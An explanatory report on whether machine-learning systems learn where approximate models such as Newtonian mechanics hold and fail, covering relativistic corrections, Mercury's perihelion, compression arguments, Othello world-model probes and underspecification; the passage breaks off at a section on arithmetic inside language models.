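# Shallow and deep knowledge: whether AI systems learn where approximate models hold and where they fail

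## What it means to know where an approximation holds

An approximate model is a simplified description of some part of the world that gives nearly correct answers under some conditions and poor ones under others. Most formulas in daily scientific use are approximate. A well-known example is Newtonian mechanics, the theory of motion and gravity that Isaac Newton published in 1687. Engineers still use it to design bridges and aircraft, although physicists have known since Albert Einstein's work of 1905 that it is inaccurate for bodies moving near the speed of light. A person can use Newton's formulas for a lifetime without learning where they fail, why they fail, or what replaces them. Researchers disagree about whether machine-learning systems, which get their abilities from data, learn these things.

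### Kinetic energy and momentum

In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy (the energy of its motion) of ½mv². In special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The factor γ equals 1 when the body is at rest and grows without limit as v approaches c.

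The two formulas look unrelated until one expands γ as a series in v/c:

γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

Subtracting 1 and multiplying by mc² gives

(γ − 1)mc² = ½mv² × [1 + ¾(v/c)² + …]

Newton's expression for kinetic energy is the first term in the series expansion of Einstein's, and it is too low by a fraction of roughly ¾(v/c)². For an airliner at 250 metres a second, the shortfall is about five parts in ten trillion, which no instrument on board could detect. It reaches 1% at about 0.115c, or 35,000 kilometres a second. The error estimate is also an approximation with a limited range, because it omits higher terms of the series that matter at high speeds. At half the speed of light it gives 18.75%, while the exact formulas give 19.2%. At 0.9c it gives 61%, while the true shortfall is 69%.

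For momentum, Newton's formula gives mv and the relativistic formula gives γmv, so the leading relative error is ½(v/c)², two thirds of the error in kinetic energy. Newton's value therefore stays within 1% up to about 0.14c. The table gives the approximate speed at which each Newtonian formula reaches a given error.

| Tolerated error | Kinetic energy | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.037c | 0.045c |
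| 1% | 0.115c | 0.14c |
| 10% | 0.36c | 0.44c |

At 0.13c, a physicist who can tolerate a 1% error can use Newton's formula for momentum but not his formula for kinetic energy. The speed at which Newtonian mechanics fails therefore depends on the quantity being calculated and the error allowed.

### Mercury

Newtonian physics can fail even at low speeds. Mercury's orbit gave astronomers their first clear sign that Newton's gravity was incomplete, although Mercury, the fastest planet, averages only about 47 kilometres a second, or 0.00016c. At that speed, the Newtonian formula for its kinetic energy is off by about two parts in a hundred million.

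If only the Sun pulled on it, a Newtonian planet would trace the same ellipse for ever. The other planets pull as well, and they slowly turn the ellipse, so that its perihelion (the point closest to the Sun) creeps forward. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier added up these pulls and found that the total fell short of the observed advance. In modern figures the gap is 43 arcseconds a century, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. In general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, the Sun alone turns the orbit. Will (2018), in *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance*, gives the advance per orbit as

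Δϖ = 6πGm / (c²p), with p = a(1 − e²)

where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the Sun, a half the long axis of the ellipse and e its eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle. For the Sun, Gm/c² is 1.477 kilometres. Mercury has a = 57.9 million kilometres and e = 0.2056, so p is about 55.5 million kilometres. The formula then gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes 415.2 orbits in a century, and 415.2 × 0.1035 is 43.0.

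Measurements agree closely. *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2017) used radio distances to a NASA probe orbiting Mercury and put the perihelion's total advance at 575.31 arcseconds a century, with an uncertainty of 0.0015. The other planets account for about 532.3 arcseconds of this, and the relativistic effect of the Sun's mass accounts for 42.98. A Newtonian calculation therefore misses about 7.5% of the advance, even though it gets Mercury's kinetic energy right to two parts in a hundred million.

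The reason is that every orbit adds the same small angle in the same direction. How long Newton's answer stays usable depends on the tolerance. The error in the direction of the perihelion exceeds one arcsecond after a little over two years, but takes more than eight thousand years to exceed one degree.

Astronomers took half a century to learn whether the misfit in Mercury's orbit came from unseen matter or from an error in Newton's law. Some proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, and others adjusted the inverse-square law. Vulcan was a reasonable guess, since Le Verrier had already explained a misfit in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and observers had then found Neptune. According to Will, Einstein tested his own draft theories against Mercury's orbit. He gave up a 1912 theory that produced the wrong number, and in November 1915 he saw that his new one produced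 the right number. Measuring how far a theory falls short also requires correct inputs to that theory, and in the 1960s one of these inputs, the Sun's shape, came into dispute. The physicist Robert Dicke and his collaborators claimed that the Sun was flattened enough to contribute four arcseconds under Newton's theory, which would have left only 39 for relativity to explain. Park and colleagues put that contribution at 0.03 arcseconds.

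### Validity domains and boundaries

Measuring the error of an approximate model requires a reference model, a more accurate description to compare it with. In the cases so far, the reference model has been relativity. The controlling ratio is the dimensionless number that determines whether the approximation holds. For kinetic energy and momentum, it is v/c. For the turning of an orbit, it is Gm/(c²p), which is close to (v/c)² for a planet, and the effect accumulates with each orbit. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same effects dominate, so that one approximation works throughout.

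The validity domain of an approximation is the set of conditions under which its error in a stated quantity stays below a stated tolerance. Written out, for a quantity Q and a tolerance ε, it contains every condition x for which

|Q_approx(x) − Q_ref(x)| ≤ ε |Q_ref(x)|

and the boundary is the edge of that set. Nothing abrupt happens to a moving body at 0.115c. The error grows smoothly, and the choice of ε puts the edge where it is.

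Experimenters who test machines on such boundaries have to make that choice too. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, built pairs of problems from 72 physical mechanisms, mostly in atmospheric science. In the "inside" version of each problem, the standard formula and the correct one agree to within 2%; in the "outside" version, they differ by at least 15%. Applied to kinetic energy, that rule would put speeds below about 0.16c inside and speeds above about 0.44c outside, and would exclude those in between. The gap makes the problems easier to score unambiguously, but such a test measures whether a system can tell clear cases apart, not how accurately it can locate the boundary.

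One of their mechanisms, which doesn't involve speed, is the trapping of heat by carbon dioxide in the air. For a small rise in concentration, the extra heating grows in proportion to the rise. Extending that straight line to a doubling from 280 parts per million gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the accepted logarithmic formula gives 3.71. The controlling ratio here is the new concentration divided by the old.

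### Shallow and deep knowledge

In this report, shallow knowledge is the ability to get right answers from a model or rule under the conditions where it works. Deep knowledge is knowledge of where the model or rule works, why it fails outside those conditions, and what replaces it there. "Deep" describes the knowledge and is unrelated to deep learning. Both terms were also used separately in the 1980s debate over rule-based programs, which *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* (Karp and Wilkins, 1989) examines.

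Depth in this sense is relative to a pair of models. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move on ellipses, and he found it by fitting curves to observations. His ellipses contain no term for a second planet, so nothing in them indicates when they will fail. From Newton's law of gravity one can derive the ellipse for a planet that feels only the Sun, and one can also derive how fast a third body turns it. For a body of mass m₃ on a circular orbit of radius R, Will gives the turn per orbit, to leading order, as

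(3π/2) × (m₃/m) × (a/R)³ × √(1 − e²)

For Jupiter's pull on Mercury, the formula gives about 155 arcseconds a century, close to the 154 from the full calculation by Park and colleagues. For Venus, it gives 148, while the full calculation gives 277. The formula keeps only the first term of a series in a/R, so it works well for Jupiter, where a/R is 0.07, but poorly for Venus, where a/R is 0.54. Using Newtonian gravity to find where Kepler's ellipses fail therefore introduces another approximation, which has its own limits.

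Keyon Vafa, a researcher quoted in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, says that Kepler's and Newton's models did equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. This contrast is behind the orbit-prediction experiments in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), where a network predicted trajectories accurately without acquiring Newton's law.

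Relativity explains when Newton's law fails, but astronomers seldom solve Einstein's equations in full for the solar system. They use an approximation that keeps corrections of order (v/c)² and drops the smaller ones. Will puts the next order at under a ten-millionth of the main effect on Mercury. He also identified terms that earlier discussions had not considered, a few millionths of the main effect in size, which arise because the other planets take part in the relativistic effects too. He expected the European-Japanese mission BepiColombo to be able to detect them. The spacecraft entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026, as Infobae's *Una sonda espacial logró entrar en la órbita de Mercurio* (2026) reports. Physicists expect general relativity itself to break down where quantum effects on gravity become large, but they have no agreed replacement, so nobody yet has deep knowledge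 of that boundary.

Rohrlich and Hardin (1983), in *Established Theories*, define an established theory as a mature one with known validity limits, and they argue that these limits protect it from being falsified by a successor. On that account, relativity gave people better grounds for trusting Newtonian mechanics within its limits. Before 1905, an engineer's trust in ½mv² rested on its record. Relativity made it possible to calculate the formula's error at any speed, which is a fraction of about ¾(v/c)² when v is much smaller than c.

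### Mechanisms without boundaries, and boundaries without mechanisms

The definition of deep knowledge includes knowing both where an approximation fails and why, but it is possible to know the first without the second. Between 1859 and 1915, astronomers knew a place where Newtonian gravity failed, and by how much, but had no accepted explanation. Similarly, a machine that stored a table of measured errors at each speed could warn correctly within the table but could not assess errors in a quantity the table left out.

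A program can also avoid an approximation's errors without knowing where the approximation holds, and this case is easier to overlook. A program that computes every kinetic energy as (γ − 1)mc² uses the right law at all speeds, but it contains no information about where ½mv² would be accurate enough, since it never uses that formula. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a model in their training experiments that answers correctly on both sides of a boundary may have learned when to switch formulas, or it may have adopted one general formula for both. For kinetic energy, using the general formula everywhere does no harm. Not knowing where the approximation holds becomes a problem when the general calculation takes too much computation to run every time, as in weather forecasting, or when nobody has a general formula.

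### Four abilities

"Knowing where an approximation holds" covers four abilities, and experiments on machines usually measure only one or two of them. Applying a formula means computing with it, such as using a car's mass and speed to calculate its kinetic energy, ½mv². Judging means telling whether the formula holds in a given case, such as recognizing that ½mv² fails for a proton moving at half the speed of light. Replacing means supplying the right formula when the usual one fails. Discovering means finding an unknown boundary from evidence. Le Verrier discovered such a boundary but could not replace the theory that failed there, which Einstein did 56 years later.

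A language model trained on textbooks can state that Newtonian mechanics fails near the speed of light. This shows that it can recall a boundary people found, but it is not evidence that the model could find a new one. Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses "trap" tasks, which change one condition of an ordinary problem so that the usual method no longer applies. A system that fails such a task may not have noticed the change, or it may have noticed but had no better formula.

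Ran and colleagues tested these possibilities separately and found that at least one model had some of the abilities without the others. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to solve each problem and judge whether the standard formula was valid for it. When the model gave a wrong answer outside the formula's domain, that answer matched the standard formula's value about half the time, whether the model had judged the formula valid (52%) or invalid (53%). On 17 of the mechanisms, the model could seldom produce the correct replacement formula but applied it almost perfectly when the prompt contained it, which raised its accuracy outside the domain from 23% to 97%.

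### Machine-learning terms

The systems discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A transformer is a neural network that uses self-attention to process a sequence, such as a sentence or a list of planetary positions. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes self-attention as an operation that compares inputs to each other. A language model is a network, today nearly always a transformer, that predicts the next piece of a text and produces whole answers by repeating the prediction.

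Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large and general body of data. In fine-tuning, they continue on a smaller set of chosen examples, which can show the network a formula. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If the reward is only for correct final answers, it can only favour what the network already produces occasionally.

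Many language models have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Whether this mode is on can matter more than which model is used, so readers can infer little about a model's ability from a score without knowing the setting. On 46 trap problems, Ran and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% with thinking off, while every frontier model they ran with thinking on scored between 97% and 99%.

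The training range is the set of conditions that the training data cover, and it need not match any physical regime. A network trained only on the speeds of cars is outside its training range when someone asks it about an aircraft, though ½mv² holds for both. Suppose the data run up to 0.1c and each measurement has an error of 1%. The Newtonian and relativistic energies differ by at most about 0.75% over that range, so it takes a great many measurements to tell the two formulas apart. The network's predictions at 0.5c then depend largely on its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when many fit the data.

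### Four views

There are four competing views on whether AI systems acquire deep knowledge. The first is that learning to predict broad enough data teaches a system where an approximation stops holding, because the system can't predict well on both sides of that boundary without capturing what changes there. The second is that current systems learn heuristics, rules that give right answers on familiar cases without expressing the underlying law, and don't learn where those rules fail. The third is that validity conditions must be stated explicitly, so that a program or a person can check them before relying on a formula. The fourth is that all knowledge, including human science, is a patchwork of local models. On this view, a machine that relies on local models has the same kind of knowledge as a physicist, and what matters is how well it picks the right model.

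## The view that broad enough prediction teaches the boundaries

On the first of the four views, a system that predicts varied data well has to learn where each rule applies. Suppose a network is trained to predict the kinetic energies of both trucks and accelerated protons. If it used only ½mv², it would be accurate for trucks but not for protons, and training would keep adjusting its weights until the proton predictions improved. By then, the network must contain something that treats fast bodies differently from slow ones.

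The best-known statements of this idea concern language. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it (a token is a word or part of a word). Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, made the same case to Yascha Mounk in October 2025, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. He said that a table of common phrases is enough to guess that "chips" follows "fish and", but not to make the best possible prediction. When the next word begins the answer to a question, a system that hasn't understood the question will predict that word badly.

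Both men use "understand" loosely. The narrower question that matters for approximations is whether a system must store the limits of a rule to predict well. Information theory offers a way to calculate this.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender wants to transmit data to a receiver who has the same predictive model. An outcome to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to send, so an outcome with a one-in-two chance takes 1 bit and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 10. Better predictions therefore make the message shorter. Developers pretrain language models to minimize this number of bits, summed over the training text.

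The model also takes bits to describe. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model minimizes the total bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe two ways to count these bits. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the model's parameters and then the data, so a parameter is worth including only if it saves more bits than it takes to send. In a prequential code, the sender doesn't transmit parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and train it identically on the data sent so far, using its current predictions to encode the next batch. The model's description length is then the number of bits used beyond what the finished network would have needed to encode the same data. Pretraining resembles the prequential code because most of the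 text is new to the network when it arrives.

In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, Hinton explained the abilities of large language models by saying that they find structure that different things share, because encoding it once is more efficient. His example was that GPT-4 could explain why a compost heap is like an atom bomb: the energies and timescales differ, but both are chain reactions. A hotter heap makes heat faster, and more neutrons make neutrons faster. The two do share this mechanism, but knowing this does not require knowing where the likeness ends. Heating in a compost heap slows at around 70°C because most of its microbes die, whereas the chain reaction in a bomb stops because the released energy blows the core apart.

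### A thousand measurements of kinetic energy

The kinetic-energy formulas show when a boundary is worth storing. Suppose the sender has 1,000 measurements of the kinetic energy of bodies whose masses and speeds the receiver already knows. The measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% of the predicted value. The sender can encode the data with ½mv², or with a corrected formula,

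½mv² × [1 + k(v/c)²]

where relativity gives k = ¾ at low speeds. The corrected formula requires one extra number. A thousand measurements typically pin a number down to about one of √1000, or 32, distinguishable values, so storing k takes log₂ 32, or 5 bits. This is a large-sample rule of thumb, not an exact price.

If Newton's formula misses by z standard deviations, the correction saves on average z²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72z², bits per measurement. At 0.0001c, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the miss is 7.5 parts in a billion, which is less than a millionth of the noise. At 0.3c, the true energy is 7.3% above Newton's value, so z is 7.3 and the saving is 0.72 × 53, or 38 bits. (If the noise is instead 1% of the true energy under both formulas, the saving is 33 bits.)

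| Speed of all the bodies | Bits saved per measurement | Bits saved by 1,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001c | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01c | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| 0.033c | 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.3c | 38 | 38,000 |

With 1,000 measurements, the correction becomes worth including at about 0.033c. This is well below 0.115c, where Newton's error reaches 1%, because many measurements together can reveal an error much smaller than the noise in any one of them. At 0.0001c, it would take more than 50 trillion measurements to justify the correction. One measurement at 0.3c is enough to justify it, even if the other 999 are slow.

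So the argument works only when the data include cases on both sides of the boundary. If all the bodies in the data are slow, the shortest description of their kinetic energy is ½mv², and a perfect compressor would produce it. Nothing in that formula shows that it is less accurate at 0.3c than at 0.0001c.

The sender could also list one fast body as an exception. Just identifying it among the 1,000 measurements takes about 10 bits, and each further fast body takes another 10, whereas the sender transmits k only once. This is why holders of the view expect broad data to produce laws rather than lists of exceptions. A network can learn despite random errors, which follow no law. Hinton told Sana that he trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with half the training labels wrong, and it still got its error rate down to 5% or less. This worked because the wrong labels had no pattern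 that took fewer bits to store than to ignore. But a network trained on labels that were all computed with ½mv², including those for fast protons, would learn the mistake.

The 5 bits cover the value of k but not the idea that the correction depends on (v/c)². *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calculates the bits needed for such a choice in a simple case. If both parties have agreed on nine candidate descriptions, naming one takes log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, and this overhead matters less as data accumulate. A neural network has no agreed list of formulas. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the number of bits needed to describe a setting of a transformer's weights is determined by the prior, meaning the probabilities one assigns to different settings before seeing any data. A correction that looks simple to a physicist may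 take many bits in a transformer's weights, in which case the transformer will need data on more fast bodies before storing the correction saves more bits than it takes.

Real networks may not need to be brief, since many have enough adjustable numbers to memorize their training data. In the conversation with Mounk, Hinton argued that the largest language models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples, so they must squeeze a lot of knowledge into limited space. That may be true of them, but it isn't true of a large network fitted to 1,000 measurements. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether simplicity arguments hold for networks with room to spare. In their own experiments on two standard collections of images, the model's prequential cost tracked the gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9. But the test images were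 of the same kinds as the training images, so the result supports a link between compression and success on new cases only inside the training range. That isn't enough to trust a prediction at 0.3c from data that stop at 0.0001c.

### Validity conditions in textbooks

Language models might also learn boundaries from text. Physicists have written down the limits of Newtonian mechanics, so a model need not infer them from measurements. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever described pretraining data to Patel as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". That text includes textbooks that give ½mv² with the condition that v be much smaller than c, and solved problems about fast particles that use γ. The compression argument therefore applies to physics texts too, because a library covers cases on both sides of the boundary even though most of its books don't.

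A model that has stored the sentence "valid when v is much smaller than c" can repeat it, but needs to know more to use it. Suppose a problem asks for the speed of a proton that has crossed a potential difference of 100 million volts. The problem gives no speed, so to apply the condition the solver first has to find the ratio that determines whether Newton's formula is accurate. The proton gains 100 million electronvolts, about 11% of its rest energy (mc²), and relativity gives a speed of 0.43c. Newton's formula gives 0.46c, an error of 8%. A solver who knew the sentence but went straight to ½mv² would get 0.46c and might not notice the error.

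The condition also doesn't specify a tolerance. "Much smaller" does not distinguish 0.115c, where the Newtonian kinetic energy is off by 1%, from 0.36c, where it is off by 10%. To calculate the error at a given speed, the solver needs the series expansion of γ, which many textbooks print and a model could apply to cases the book never mentions. Someone relying on the condition would also not expect Newtonian mechanics to get the precession of Mercury's perihelion wrong, since Mercury moves much more slowly than light.

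A system therefore gains more than recall from reading if it can connect the condition to the quantities in a new problem and derive how large the error will be. Hinton's point about answers gives some reason to expect this, since predicting a worked solution requires choosing the right formula. But a model can often choose the formula from vocabulary, because problems about cars use ½mv² and problems that contain the words "relativistic" or "accelerator" use γ. With those cues, it could predict most textbook solutions without calculating v/c. To find out how much the written conditions contribute, an experimenter could train two models on the same physics texts, with the conditions deleted from one copy, and test both on problems without such cues. A model can also state a condition without acting on it, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did in the tests by Ran and colleagues.

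### Board positions inside game-playing networks

If the compression argument is right, a network will develop internal variables for whatever produces its data. Hinton describes an early case in the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, which is on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. In 1985 he built a tiny language model that learned from its errors in predicting the next word. It stored no sentences but could complete some it had never seen, and it was small enough for him to inspect the features it had learned.

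The best-known evidence came from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the transformer's predicted moves changed accordingly. This second result matters more, because a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

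Their simplest probes, which only take weighted sums, had done poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network encoded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Weighted sums were enough once the probes used those labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe succeeds even on a one-layer transformer. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the standard network of this kind has 25 million adjustable numbers and picks legal moves more than 99% of the time.

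This is good evidence that prediction can produce an internal state that nobody put there, but it isn't yet evidence about boundaries, since the rules of Othello hold on every move of every game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) came closer by training single transformers on pairs of games with different rules. One pair combined classic Othello with a variant that flips only the two outermost enclosed discs. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the network has to keep track of which game it may be in.

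The network represented the board in nearly the same way for both games, and the representations diverged most on the squares most likely to differ between the games. By the last layer, the probability that a square would differ accounted for 95% of the variation in how far its representations diverged. A few components in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied. When the experimenters disabled them, the probability that the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, so an average score would barely have shown the effect. But the probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, to 1.15%.

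Another pair matched classic Othello with a game that removes enclosed discs. These games overlap very little. Chawla and colleagues expected only about 19 of the 20 million training sequences from the second game to remain legal in both games at move 10. On such sequences, a probe could still read the classic board with about 99% accuracy, but the second game's board with only about 67%. One would expect this from the kinetic-energy arithmetic, because a second description that helps in about one sequence in a million saves too few bits to be worth keeping.

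This fits the first view better than any of the other Othello work, but it also shows that the view depends on the training data. The network learned to judge which of two rule sets applied because both appeared in that data and both mattered often enough. The experimenters tried only equal mixtures of two games on one small architecture, and they did not test a network on a third set of rules.

### Failures, and what scale and reasoning might fix

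Networks have failed in experiments on orbits and in later, similar tests on Othello. People who hold the first view can reply that the model was too small, that its data were too narrow, or that it had to answer without reasoning.

History supports Hinton on the first two. He told Mounk that in the 1980s and early 1990s neural networks could read postcodes and the amounts on cheques, but could not recognize objects in ordinary photographs. Critics treated the suggestion that networks needed a thousand times more data and computing power as an excuse. The networks turned out to need about a million times more, and then they worked very well. Still, the reply is hard to test unless someone says in advance how much scale would fix a given failure. Sutskever suggested to Patel in 2025 that a model's mistake might come from something its pretraining data happened to support poorly. Researchers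 can check this, at least for small networks whose training data are fully known. If the data contain many cases on both sides of a boundary and the network still uses the wrong rule, narrow data cannot be the reason.

Sutskever said in 2023 that language models were bad at multi-step problems when they had to solve them silently but quite good when allowed to think out loud. Ran and colleagues found high scores with thinking mode on, which fits that remark. Hinton also expects reasoning to supply new training data, as it already does in chess and Go, because a system that finds two of its beliefs inconsistent has to revise one of them. For example, Newton's formulas imply that a body accelerating steadily at 10 metres a second squared would pass the speed of light within a year, which any modern textbook says is impossible. A model that put the two statements together could find that Newton's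 formulas have a limit without any measurements of fast bodies. It could not have found Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds that way, because that required observations of Mercury.

Sutskever himself now doubts that scale is enough, and no longer believes that a hundred times more of it would transform everything. In November 2025, when he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and does worse in a later career than one who practised for 100. He offered this as an analogy, not a measurement, and he thinks that better learning methods can close the gap.

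## The view that current systems learn heuristics without boundaries

Training scores a network only on its answers to the training examples. Suppose two networks give the same answers on every example, but one of them also contains a signal that rises when its formula is about to become inaccurate. Both get the same score, so training selects for the signal only if it improves some answer in the data. Hinton and Sutskever could accept this, since their argument relies on data from both sides of a boundary. Their critics think that even broad data can leave a network with many heuristics and no information about where they stop working.

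### Marcus and Mitchell

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for this view since 1998. He told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM about his original experiment, in which he trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones.

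This may be because every even binary number ends in 0, so "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" fit the training data equally well. Given 7, which is 111 in binary, the first rule returns 7 and the second returns 6. Standard training also changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. If the last digit has its own input, which is always 0 during training, the connections leading out of it never change. Marcus concluded that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

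Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis applied the argument to physics in *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (Nautilus, 2019). They criticized a network that predicted how three bodies move under gravity, because it had learned from 10,000 simulated cases in which the masses were equal and the bodies started at rest. Two numbers specify such a case, so 10,000 cases can cover the possibilities like a 100 × 100 grid, and the network only has to estimate the cases in between. The general problem takes ten numbers, so 10,000 cases would allow about 2.5 values of each.

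Marcus holds the same view of newer systems. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), he wrote that various kinds of networks generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He proposes world models as the remedy, and in *Large language models versus world models* (Marketplace, December 2025) he explained why he thinks they are the key to artificial general intelligence.

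Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more tentative. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she describes a follow-up to the Othello experiments in which students found that the network worked out the board from many small rules. One neuron represented such a rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Some of the rules were occasionally wrong and some contradicted one another, but together they nearly always gave the right board. These rules would be hard to adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

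Mitchell guesses that people form abstract models partly because their memory and processing speed are limited, while a large network can store an enormous number of specific rules. If she is right, the compression argument is weakest for the largest networks. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), she says that "you want the right answer for the right reason" so that you can trust the system.

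### Many formulas for the same data

A network trained on slow-moving bodies can score perfectly on them and still be unpredictable on fast ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different functions that do about equally well on new data from the training range.

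Suppose a network is trained to predict kinetic energy from 1,000 measurements of bodies moving at up to 0.01c, each with an error of 1%. It could learn Newton's formula, Einstein's, or one that no physicist has proposed, such as ½mv²[1 − (v/c)²]. The table gives the energies in units of mc².

| Formula | 0.01c | 0.5c | 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½mv² | 5.0000 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.125 | 0.405 |
| (γ − 1)mc² | 5.0004 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.155 | 1.294 |
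| ½mv²[1 − (v/c)²] | 4.9995 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.094 | 0.077 |

At the top of the training range, the three formulas differ by less than 0.02%. A thousand measurements fix the overall scale of the energies only to about 0.03%, so neither they nor a test on another thousand slow bodies can distinguish the formulas. The function the network learns then depends on its inductive bias and on incidental choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. The invented formula gives a body less energy at 0.9c than at 0.5c, which is absurd, but measurements of slow bodies don't contradict it. A preference for simplicity would rule it out, but would select Newton's formula instead.

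D'Amour and colleagues show the same problem in a standard model of epidemics. New infections occur at the rate β(I/N)S, where I is the number of people infected, S the number still susceptible, N the population and β the transmission rate. Infected people stay infectious for D days on average. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 a day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and 4.5% in the second. Exponential growth is an approximation that fails once the disease has reached many people, and data from the period when it holds don't determine what happens afterwards.

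They then looked for the effect in full-sized networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not help predict its score on the pixelated ones.

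A larger network, pretrained on many more images, did better on both, averaging 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones. But the ambiguity remained, as its copies still varied far more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. When the experimenters changed the contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

The most direct evidence about boundaries comes from ten copies of a network that D'Amour and colleagues trained to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For two of the copies, they compared the predicted probabilities with how often patients had the disease. The two copies' probabilities were about equally accurate for the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly in accuracy for a fifth type. So training had not determined how confident a network would be outside its training range, just as it had not determined the network's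 answers there.

### Shortcuts

The training data in those experiments did not favour a good function over a bad one, but in other cases the data sometimes favour the bad one. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that earlier machine-learning systems often solved problems through "shortcuts", surface features correlated with the right answer, without learning the concept their developers intended.

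D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and co-workers of a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The network relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink was real evidence, since a doctor may know things about a patient that a photograph doesn't show. A network that used it would therefore score better on new photographs of the same kind than one that ignored it. But a network meant to help with diagnosis has to work on photographs that no doctor has marked yet.

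A network could also learn a shortcut instead of a physical boundary. Suppose the training data contain only slow trucks and fast protons. A network could predict every kinetic energy in the data correctly by using ½mv² for heavy bodies and the relativistic formula for light ones. It would then switch formulas according to mass instead of speed, even though the data covered both sides of the boundary. For a spacecraft at half the speed of light, it would wrongly use Newton's formula. To prevent this, the data have to vary speed independently of anything else that could serve as a cue. Similarly, the accurate orbit predictions in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* implied force laws that were not Newton's.

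### Arithmetic inside language models

Physical laws are hard to look for inside a large language model. Arithmetic procedures are easier to look for because they are exact and textbooks describe them. If prediction leads networks to compact laws, one might expect to find such a procedure inside the model.

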